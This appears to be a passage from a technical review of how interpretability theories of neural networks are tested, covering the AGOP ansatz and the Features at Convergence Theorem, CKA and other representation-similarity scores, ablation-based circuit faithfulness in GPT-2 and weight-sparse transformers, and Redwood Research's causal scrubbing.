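Tansley and colleagues also give a nonlinear example in which no exponent works. The target function adds the positive parts of two numbers, so (3, −2) gives 3 and (3, 2) gives 5. A ReLU network with two hidden neurons and no bias terms can compute this in essentially one way, with the identity as its first weight matrix, so the Gram matrix is also the identity. If the inputs fall equally often in all four combinations of signs, each input affects the output half the time and both affect it a quarter of the time. The AGOP is therefore one quarter of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Raising it to any positive power leaves the off-diagonal entries positive, so the result is never proportional to the identity.

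The usual similarity scores would be high despite this failure. The cosine similarity between the two sides is 0.89 with an exponent of 1 and 0.97 with an exponent of 1/2. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each matrix's average entry before comparing the matrices. Here the matrices are proportional after that subtraction, so the correlation is exactly 1.

Tansley and colleagues add one more neuron, with incoming weights of (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero, so it has no effect on the output. The Gram matrix then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the ansatz holds exactly with an exponent of 1. Weight decay would shrink such a neuron away in practice, so the example doesn't represent an ordinary trained network. But it proves that the ansatz can go from false to exactly true without any change in what the network computes.

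A network can match the AGOP of the target function without having learned that function. For example, adding a large constant to every output makes the outputs wrong but doesn't change the AGOP. Functions with similar outputs can also have very different AGOPs. Tansley and colleagues add a tiny, very fast ripple to the function that returns x₂. In one version, the ripple never changes the output by more than 0.1, yet the AGOPs of the original and rippled functions have a cosine similarity of only 0.02.

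### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with a formula that takes a few lines to derive. Let h be the input to a layer, and suppose the network uses the matrix W only to compute Wh. Training minimises the average loss plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖². Once training has converged, the gradient of this total is zero:

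λW + (1/n) Σ uᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

Here uᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's output. Now multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀuᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which we can call vᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem, known as FACT:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ vᵢhᵢᵀ.

This has no exponent to tune, and it applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, as long as λ is above zero.

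Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built a case where the predictions of FACT and the ansatz differ. A two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs learns the function τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with τ = 0.02. All but one in 100,000 training examples are the point (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest come from a wider spread of values. At the common point, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP. But the rare examples require the network to learn the whole function, and the x₃x₄ term has a coefficient fifty times larger, so the weights mostly represent that term. After a million training steps, the right-hand side of FACT had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW, while the AGOP's was below 0.068. Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any fixed exponent, settings like these can make the ansatz's score arbitrarily close to zero.

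These data are very artificial. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained five-layer networks on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, FACT generally had the higher correlation with WᵀW at the end of training, but the ansatz's correlation did not collapse. They attribute the usual agreement between the two formulas to the fact that, in a simplified setting, both add up the same products of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. On modular addition, the pair weights in the two formulas were almost proportional.

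### Predictions and identities

FACT's score of 0.994, against 0.068 for the ansatz, is weak evidence that FACT explains the network, because FACT would hold whatever the network had learned. A network that memorised the whole addition table and one that adds by rotating angles both satisfy it, provided that each has converged with weight decay. The right-hand side is computed from the trained network's own activations and gradients, so a near-perfect match shows that the gradient of the training objective is close to zero, but very little about the algorithm.

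The timing of the match confirms this. In networks trained on small photographs, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the correlation was low for most of training, then rose sharply to nearly 1 as the networks finished fitting their examples. They say there is no reason to expect a match earlier.

Im and colleagues' formulas for transformer weights use only word counts from the training text, so they could have failed to match the trained weights. As a rule, a match is a successful prediction if someone could have computed the predicted matrix before training began. If the calculation needs the trained weights, some or all of the match may be guaranteed by the calculation itself.

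The ansatz falls between these cases. It can fail, so it isn't an identity, but the learned weights W appear on both sides of the comparison. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) point out in *Feature learning as alignment* that, by the chain rule, the AGOP equals WᵀKW, where K is the average gradient outer product taken at the layer's output instead of its input. The comparison is therefore between WᵀW and WᵀKW, which would match perfectly by construction if K were the identity.

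Beaglehole and colleagues measured how much of the score came from this overlap. In their example, K was far from the identity, and the trained network scored 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues (its strengths along its main directions) but random directions, the score was still 0.53. The rise from 0.53 to 0.93 shows that training did align W with K, but a reader who saw only the 0.93 would greatly overrate the finding.

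The experiment also tested a prediction that could have failed. The network had to learn a sum of products of five of its inputs. Because the experimenters chose this function, they could compute its gradient outer product without any network. That matrix is zero outside the block for those five inputs, and the trained network's Gram matrix resembled it. This test requires a known target function, which nobody has for tasks such as recognising lipstick.

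Researchers have also used these formulas to learn features without a neural network. The recursive feature machine, from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, fits a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples, then uses the ansatz to compute a new matrix W for measuring that similarity, and repeats. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a version that uses FACT. Averaged over 120 tabular datasets, the FACT version was 85.2% accurate and the ansatz version 85.1%, compared with 83.7% for a kernel method that learned no features, so both formulas can find useful features. Both versions also learned addition modulo 61 perfectly, but with different matrices, so we can't infer from a formula's success in this procedure which features a particular neural network has found.

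### Comparing activations instead of weights

A theory that gives an algorithm may predict activations instead of weights, and researchers have many scores for comparing activations. The most widely used is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To compute the common linear version, one runs the same n inputs through two networks and subtracts each neuron's average activation. One then makes an n-by-n table for each network, containing the inner product of its activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables.

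These tables are Gram matrices of activations. Reordering or rotating the neurons leaves CKA unchanged, which helps when comparing networks that started from different random weights. But the directions in which activations vary most still dominate, so a change can destroy important information and barely change the score.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) progressively deleted directions from the last-layer activations of BERT, a language model, starting with those in which the activations varied least. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations, to judge whether a film review was positive. They counted the damage as detectable once it was larger, on a given similarity measure, than the difference between two networks trained from different random starts.

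| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at first, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Projection-weighted CCA finds correlated directions in the two sets. Projection-weighted CCA seems the best of the three here, but Ding and colleagues found that it has the opposite fault. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random initialization were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model.

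The reverse manipulation, changing CKA without changing behaviour, is just as easy. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers. CKA rated all the layers as similar in one resulting network (85.5% accuracy) and all as different in another (85.4%). They also made the grid of scores form pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3%.

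In their theory, moving some of the activations a long way in one direction makes that direction dominate CKA, as the 10 dominates diag(10, 1). The move doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. In one test, Davari and colleagues shifted the activations for a whole class of images in this way. CKA fell to 0, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and the shifted activations. They also found that a network they had trained to have high CKA scores had moved part of one class far from the rest, although they hadn't explicitly trained it to do so.

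Davari and colleagues add that such shifts may never arise in many applications, and that the danger is greatest when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. This caveat is fair, but a safety case may well concern a model that someone else trained.

Braun and colleagues extended their elephant example to a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also used linear regression to predict one linear network's activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on how the weights solved the task, for example whether they were as small as possible, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

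### Scores that rise with the size of the model

Even without tampering, CKA can give unrelated representations a high score. For pure noise with d neurons and n inputs, a calculation using random Gram matrices gives an expected score of about d/(n + d). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined comparisons with up to eight neurons per input, and at that ratio noise would score about 0.89. Real activations vary in fewer directions than noise does, so their chance score is usually lower, but it still rises with width. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs that could score highly by chance.

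Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which inputs are paired across the two networks and recomputing the score each time. They find the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum in every shuffle.

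The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one handles images and the other text. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a score based on which inputs are nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations do increasingly match in which inputs are close to each other, but most of the apparent match in overall geometry came from model size.

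Other recent work addresses the sampling error directly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version of CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no estimate of CKA from a limited sample can be unbiased, but that a related distance can be estimated without bias. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the standard measures are all poorly suited to highly curved arrangements of activations.

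Estimating geometric similarity more accurately does not make it a measure of functional similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports on a benchmark that compared more than 20 measures with differences in networks' accuracy and predictions, and no measure was consistently best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a more direct test, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measures how well the hybrid works. CKA scores could differ considerably from the results of this test, and their numerical values had no intuitive meaning.

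### Controls that make a score informative

A similarity score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a matrix that isn't expected to be right. The shuffled inputs and Beaglehole and colleagues' random directions both provide such a baseline, and an untrained network is another good choice. In one of Tansley and colleagues' five-layer networks, the two sides of the ansatz had a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. One likely reason for the high initial score is that taking a fifth root brings large and small values closer together, so both matrices started out close to a multiple of the identity. Gröger and colleagues' rescaling can make such results easier to interpret by setting the baseline score to zero. With the random-direction score of 0.53 as the baseline, the 0.93 becomes (0.93 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.85.

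Ruling out a rival theory takes stronger evidence than ruling out noise. If diag(10, −1) is a plausible alternative, a theory's score of 0.98 against the learned weights is not enough to rule it out. Similarity scores can also distinguish two theories only if their predictions differ for the network being tested. On modular addition, the ansatz and FACT weight pairs of examples so similarly that a high score for one is little evidence against the other, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues had to design a dataset to distinguish them.

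Finally, a tester can weight the residual by its effect on the output. Let R = W − T be the difference between the learned and predicted matrices, after matching up the neurons and settling the scale. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to what the layer produces. On an input h to the layer, the error changes the output by roughly g·Rh, and the weighted residual is

√(average of (g·Rh)²) / √(average of (g·Wh)²).

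In the toy network, g is (0, 1). For the theory diag(10, −1), the ordinary residual is 20% of the norm of the learned weights, but the weighted residual is 200%. For diag(0, 1), the route theory's closest match, the weighted residual is zero even though the cosine similarity is low.

The toy network is linear, so these figures are exact. In a nonlinear network, the gradient describes only small changes, and the transformer experiment's residuals of 44% and 71% aren't small. To find the effect of residuals that large, the tester has to remove them from the network and measure the loss.

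## Removing the explained or the unexplained part

Ablation can test a theory in two ways. If deleting the part of the network that the theory names makes the behaviour disappear, that part is necessary. The part is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is deleted. Im and colleagues ran only the necessity test on their transformer.

The two results can differ. Suppose a network computes the same answer in two separate places and outputs the larger of the two values. Either copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary, since deleting one leaves the other. In contrast, the matrix that turns words into vectors is necessary but not sufficient, since a language model can do almost nothing without it or with it alone.

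Researchers usually state the theory as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). The whole network is also a circuit by this definition. It passes both tests but explains nothing, so a circuit's size matters as well as its score.

### What goes in the gap

Later components still need an input when an earlier one is gone, so the tester has to choose a replacement value. Three choices are common:

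- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation copies the value that the component takes on a different input, often one altered so that the right answer changes.

Setting a component's output to zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on its usual value. Mean and resampling ablation keep the network closer to normal operation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these methods delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever stays constant.

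The usual score is normalised faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Here m measures performance, usually as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. "Empty" is the network with every component ablated.

The same circuit can score very differently depending on the ablation. Take an invented network that must finish a sentence with either "Mary" or "John". Its logit for Mary minus its logit for John is a × b + c:

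- Component A gives a = 2 when Mary is right and −2 when John is right.
- Component B is an amplifier and gives b = 3 on every sentence.
- Component C gives c = 1 for Mary and −1 for John.

Both answers are equally common, and the proposed circuit contains only A. On a sentence whose answer is Mary, the full network scores 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

| Ablation | Circuit only | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
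|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 × 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0/7 = 0% |
| Mean | 2 × 3 + 0 = 6 | 0 × 3 + 0 = 0 | 6/7 = 86% |
| Resampling from a John sentence | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 | −2 × 3 − 1 = −7 | 12/14 = 86% |

Zero ablation switches the amplifier off, while mean and resampling ablation leave it on because b never varies. Both results are valid, since whether the amplifier belongs in the explanation depends on what the tester wants to explain. The resampling score matches the mean score only because the formula subtracts the empty network's score. Dividing the circuit's score by the full network's without that subtraction would give 5/7, or 71%.

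Faithfulness can also exceed 100%. If C lowered the score, with c = −1 on this sentence, the full network would score 5 and the mean-ablated circuit would still score 6, giving a faithfulness of 120%. That doesn't make the circuit a better explanation, because the circuit omits something the network does.

None of these numbers depends on the theory's account of what A does. A researcher who believed A was a grammar checker would measure the same 86%. Ablation tests where a computation happens, so claims about what each component does need separate evidence.

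### A model case: modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ran both tests on a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 epochs it learned to add the rest correctly.

Their theory is a specific version of the clock-face strategy. For a few frequencies k, with w = 2πk/113, the network represents an input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The last matrices compute the logit for each candidate answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies, as in Gromov's formula. Gromov and colleagues describe the algorithm in their own two-layer networks as majority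 voting among frequencies.

The weights fit this theory very closely. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the last two matrices to get a single map from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 logits. They approximated this map with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five key frequencies, and the residual had less than 0.55% of the map's norm. They had picked the frequencies by looking at the trained network, but the fit could easily have failed, since any ten of the 113 directions would leave a residual of about 95% in a random map.

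The neurons fit less closely. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷.

Nanda and colleagues then wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b and ablated frequencies instead of neurons. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

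They also turned the two directions of ablation into measures they could track during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in w(a + b) at the key frequencies. *Excluded loss* is the loss when the logits lose only the key frequencies. They measured excluded loss on the training examples to see how much of the performance there came from memorisation.

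| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Falls on training examples only |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly on unseen examples |

So the network was already coming to depend on the key frequencies thousands of epochs before its ordinary loss showed any change.

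The paper plots excluded loss as a curve, but it gives exact figures for a closely related ablation of the final network. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten key directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.

These results are convincing because they include both directions and use the loss. Accuracy after deleting the other frequencies would have been a poor test. Suppose a network has stored the entire addition table and gives the right answer a logit of 20 and every other answer a logit of 0. Its logits contain all 56 frequencies in equal strength. If any five of them are kept and the rest deleted, the right answer still has the highest logit on every pair, so a tester who only counted right answers would accept the Fourier theory for a network that is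 a lookup table. The loss, which can be calculated for this example, is very different before and after the deletion.

| Network | Intact | Five frequencies kept | Five frequencies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues' transformer | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.27 |
| Imaginary lookup table | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Language models rarely have such a clean set of frequencies. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, on a task they called indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

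Their circuit has 26 attention heads. One group detects that a name has occurred twice. A second group uses this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers then copies the remaining name. Smaller groups support these steps, and a group of negative name movers makes the right answer less likely.

Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with their means over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Means over the task's own sentences would have removed too little, because one name always occurs twice in those sentences and the means would have preserved that information. The researchers then judged the circuit by three criteria.

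**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. The model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit achieved 87% of that. This test kept every MLP block in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not the entire mechanism.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. This catches a circuit that includes only one of two redundant copies. There are too many subsets of 26 heads to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads and a greedy search for the worst case. The random subsets and whole groups produced small gaps between the circuit and the model, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails this criterion badly in the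 worst case.

**Minimality** requires every head to affect the result, at least when some other heads are removed. Each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues also built a naive version without the negative name movers or backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, or about 97% of it, but random deletions easily showed that the circuit was incomplete.

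The backup heads also show how a necessity test can mislead. When Wang and colleagues deleted all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads began to do the same job. That result alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter. The model doesn't need the backups in normal operation, and it is debatable whether an explanation of its normal behaviour should include them.

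### Scores that depend on the method

How much confidence does the 87% deserve? Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that each had used a different method of ablation. They then retested the indirect-object circuit while changing one choice at a time:

- Deleting edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
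- Ablating every word position, instead of respecting the positions the circuit specifies, lowered the scores.
- Averaging each prompt's percentage, instead of taking the percentage of the averages, raised them substantially.

Across these methods, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with edges and specific positions, had a median well over 100%. With the method fixed, scores varied even more between individual prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

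Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler wrote from a known program. The program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and breaks the program. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on this model and a similar one, but all three recovered the correct circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined those circuits with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

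They conclude that a circuit is only well defined relative to a method of ablation. That is right for the choice between zero ablation and resampling ablation, which correspond to different questions about the network. The conclusion is less reassuring about the order of averaging, which changes the score but not the explanation.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score also needs a baseline. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, and circuits for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), completing Python documentation (docstring) and choosing a later year (greater-than).

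The strictest tests need no random circuits of the same size:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the tester has added to the circuit.

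| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence failures do not show that the circuits perform much worse than the model. A circuit that recovered 99.9% of the model's score on every input would fail, because the model would score higher every time. The equivalence and independence tests can also be too lenient, since a circuit passes unless the data show a difference, and a small dataset may not reveal one. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

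They then compared each circuit with 100 random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This rules out the idea that any large enough part of the network would be equally faithful.

Deleting any of the four circuits did more damage than deleting random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But with resampling, deleting the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than deleting the entire model. Zero ablation did not produce this pattern. It probably arises because resampling every component runs the model normally on the altered prompt, whereas resampling only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that deleting a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

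### What later benchmarks found

Mueller and colleagues tried to standardise these scores in MIB, which covers four tasks and several language models. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help performance, and reproducing the model's behaviour, including its faults. MIB has a separate metric for each goal, computed over many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), for the first goal, is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), for the second, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and zero is best.

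*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the best methods reached a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The best CPR on the same task was 2.43, so those circuits averaged more than twice the full model's logit difference. High CPR therefore identifies helpful components but doesn't measure how well a circuit explains the model.

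The results also support Miller and colleagues' warning. Edge attribution patching, a standard method, estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Arad and colleagues tested all circuits with resampling. The method's CMD on the GPT-2 task was 0.03 when it had also used resampling to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it had used means. The resampling version did better in all eleven combinations of model and task. We can't tell whether using means produces worse circuits or merely different ones without matching tests under mean ablation.

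Researchers still disagree about the metrics. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, because including them early lowers faithfulness. Scores also may not carry over to slightly different prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit with 5% of the edges had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

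### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

If ordinary networks are too tangled for clean ablations, researchers can train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

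They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To extract a circuit, they gave an on-off switch to every node, which could be as small as a single neuron or attention channel. They used gradient descent to set the switches, minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. They fixed the nodes that were off at their mean over the whole training distribution. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right completion.

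At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary transformer of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse ablation, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance. After pruning, they rescaled and shifted the final logits to reduce the loss, which slightly favours their circuits. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

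They also say that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs. The circuit must still work when a node outside it is set to any value that node takes in ordinary text, not just its average. In early experiments they found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also requires values that the theory treats as equivalent to be interchangeable, which held for only some tasks.

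Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against three objections. The first is that averages can push a network into states it never normally enters. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that it should then hurt much more often than help. The second is that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. They think this is more likely to understate a circuit's quality than to overstate it. The third is that averaging may remove variation the model needs, and they offer the reverse ablation as a partial check.

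They also argue against resampling activations between paired prompts. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations within the pair leaves information about the name intact, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Replacing activations with their averages over all the training text disrupts that information, so the test can detect this part.

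This last argument is strong, but it supports resampling from a wider range of text at least as much as it supports using averages. The reply about unusual states is weaker, because Gao and colleagues didn't choose the deletions at random. Their method searched for deletions that kept the loss low, so it would tend to freeze a node at its mean if that helped keep the loss low. The reverse ablation shows that the circuit is necessary, but not that the deleted nodes are irrelevant.

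Gao and colleagues' best evidence does not use ablation. Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. When they tried long lists on the intact model, it made those mistakes, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

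## Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

An ablation score does not depend on what a theory says the surviving components compute. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test that part of a theory as well. Its 2022 post, *Causal Scrubbing*, starts from the observation that any account of what a component represents implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. If a component only records whether a string starts with "a", its activation on "abb" should be able to replace its activation on "aab" without harming performance. A tester can make every swap the account allows and check whether the network still performs its task.

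### The algorithm

A hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph of the network, whose nodes can be layers or single attention heads and whose last node computes the loss
- a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, whose nodes compute readable quantities such as "the first two letters match"
- a mapping that pairs each node of the explanation with a node of the network.

The mapping doesn't specify how to read a value off an activation, because the algorithm never needs to. It works backwards from the output:

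1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and note its correct answer.
2. Take each node that feeds the output and has a counterpart in the explanation. For each one, draw a new input at random from those that give the counterpart the same value as the reference does.
3. With that new input as the reference, do the same for the nodes that feed this node, and continue back to the network's inputs.
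4. Wherever a feeding node has no counterpart, use its activation on an input drawn from the whole dataset.
5. Run the network forwards on this patchwork and compute the loss against the correct answer from step 1.

The average over many repetitions is the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is right, it should equal the network's ordinary loss.

Suppose the inputs are the eight three-letter strings of a's and b's, all equally common, and the right answer is "yes" if the first two letters match. A small network has one node for each letter, a node m that combines them, and an output that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The hypothesis is that the output depends only on whether the first two letters match. The node m represents whether they match, the nodes for the first two letters represent those letters, and the node for the third letter has no counterpart in the hypothesis's graph.

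Suppose the reference is aab, so the right answer is yes. For m, the tester needs a string whose first two letters match, and draws bba. The first letter node then needs a string that starts with b, and the second needs one with b in second place. The tester draws bab and abb. The third node can take its value from any string, say aba. The network therefore receives b, b and a, from three strings for which the right answer is no. If the hypothesis is correct, the network still answers yes, and the scrubbed loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss.

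A rival hypothesis is that the output depends only on the first letter. Scrubbing then takes the second letter from a random string, so the network is wrong half the time. The scrubbed loss rises to (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

To put these numbers on a common scale, Redwood Research reports the loss recovered:

(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − network's loss)

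The baseline is usually the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. In the toy network this baseline is also 1.204, so the match hypothesis recovers 100% and the first-letter hypothesis 0%. A partly correct hypothesis with a scrubbed loss of 0.5 would recover 64%.

Giving both answers a probability of one half requires no knowledge of the input and yields a loss of 0.693, which is lower than the shuffled baseline. With 0.693 as the baseline, the same partly correct hypothesis recovers only 33%. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account by the same team, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling gives a higher loss than an uninformed guess, but they prefer it because they want to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. They also warn that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and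 is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

### The bracket classifier

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The starting hypothesis was that two attention heads check the first condition, a third checks the second, and nothing else passes useful information directly to the output.

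The researchers then changed the hypothesis in two ways. Some changes corrected it, which should raise the score. Others made it more specific, which allows more swaps and usually lowers the score.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered, shuffled baseline | Loss recovered, constant-guess baseline (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers, one checks nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 10% |
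| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 50% |
| As above, with an account of where the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 10% |
| Instead, with an account of how the third head checks each position | 0.97 | 77% | −70% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of an earlier head's attention | 0.68 | 84% | −20% |
| Both accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | −110% |

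The last column uses a different baseline. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so assigning every string a 26% probability of being balanced gives a loss of about 0.57. The network's loss under the most detailed hypothesis is more than twice that.

That comparison is harsh because scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The final hypothesis does better on accuracy, since the scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Still, the scrubbed loss doesn't support reading 72% as a mostly complete explanation.

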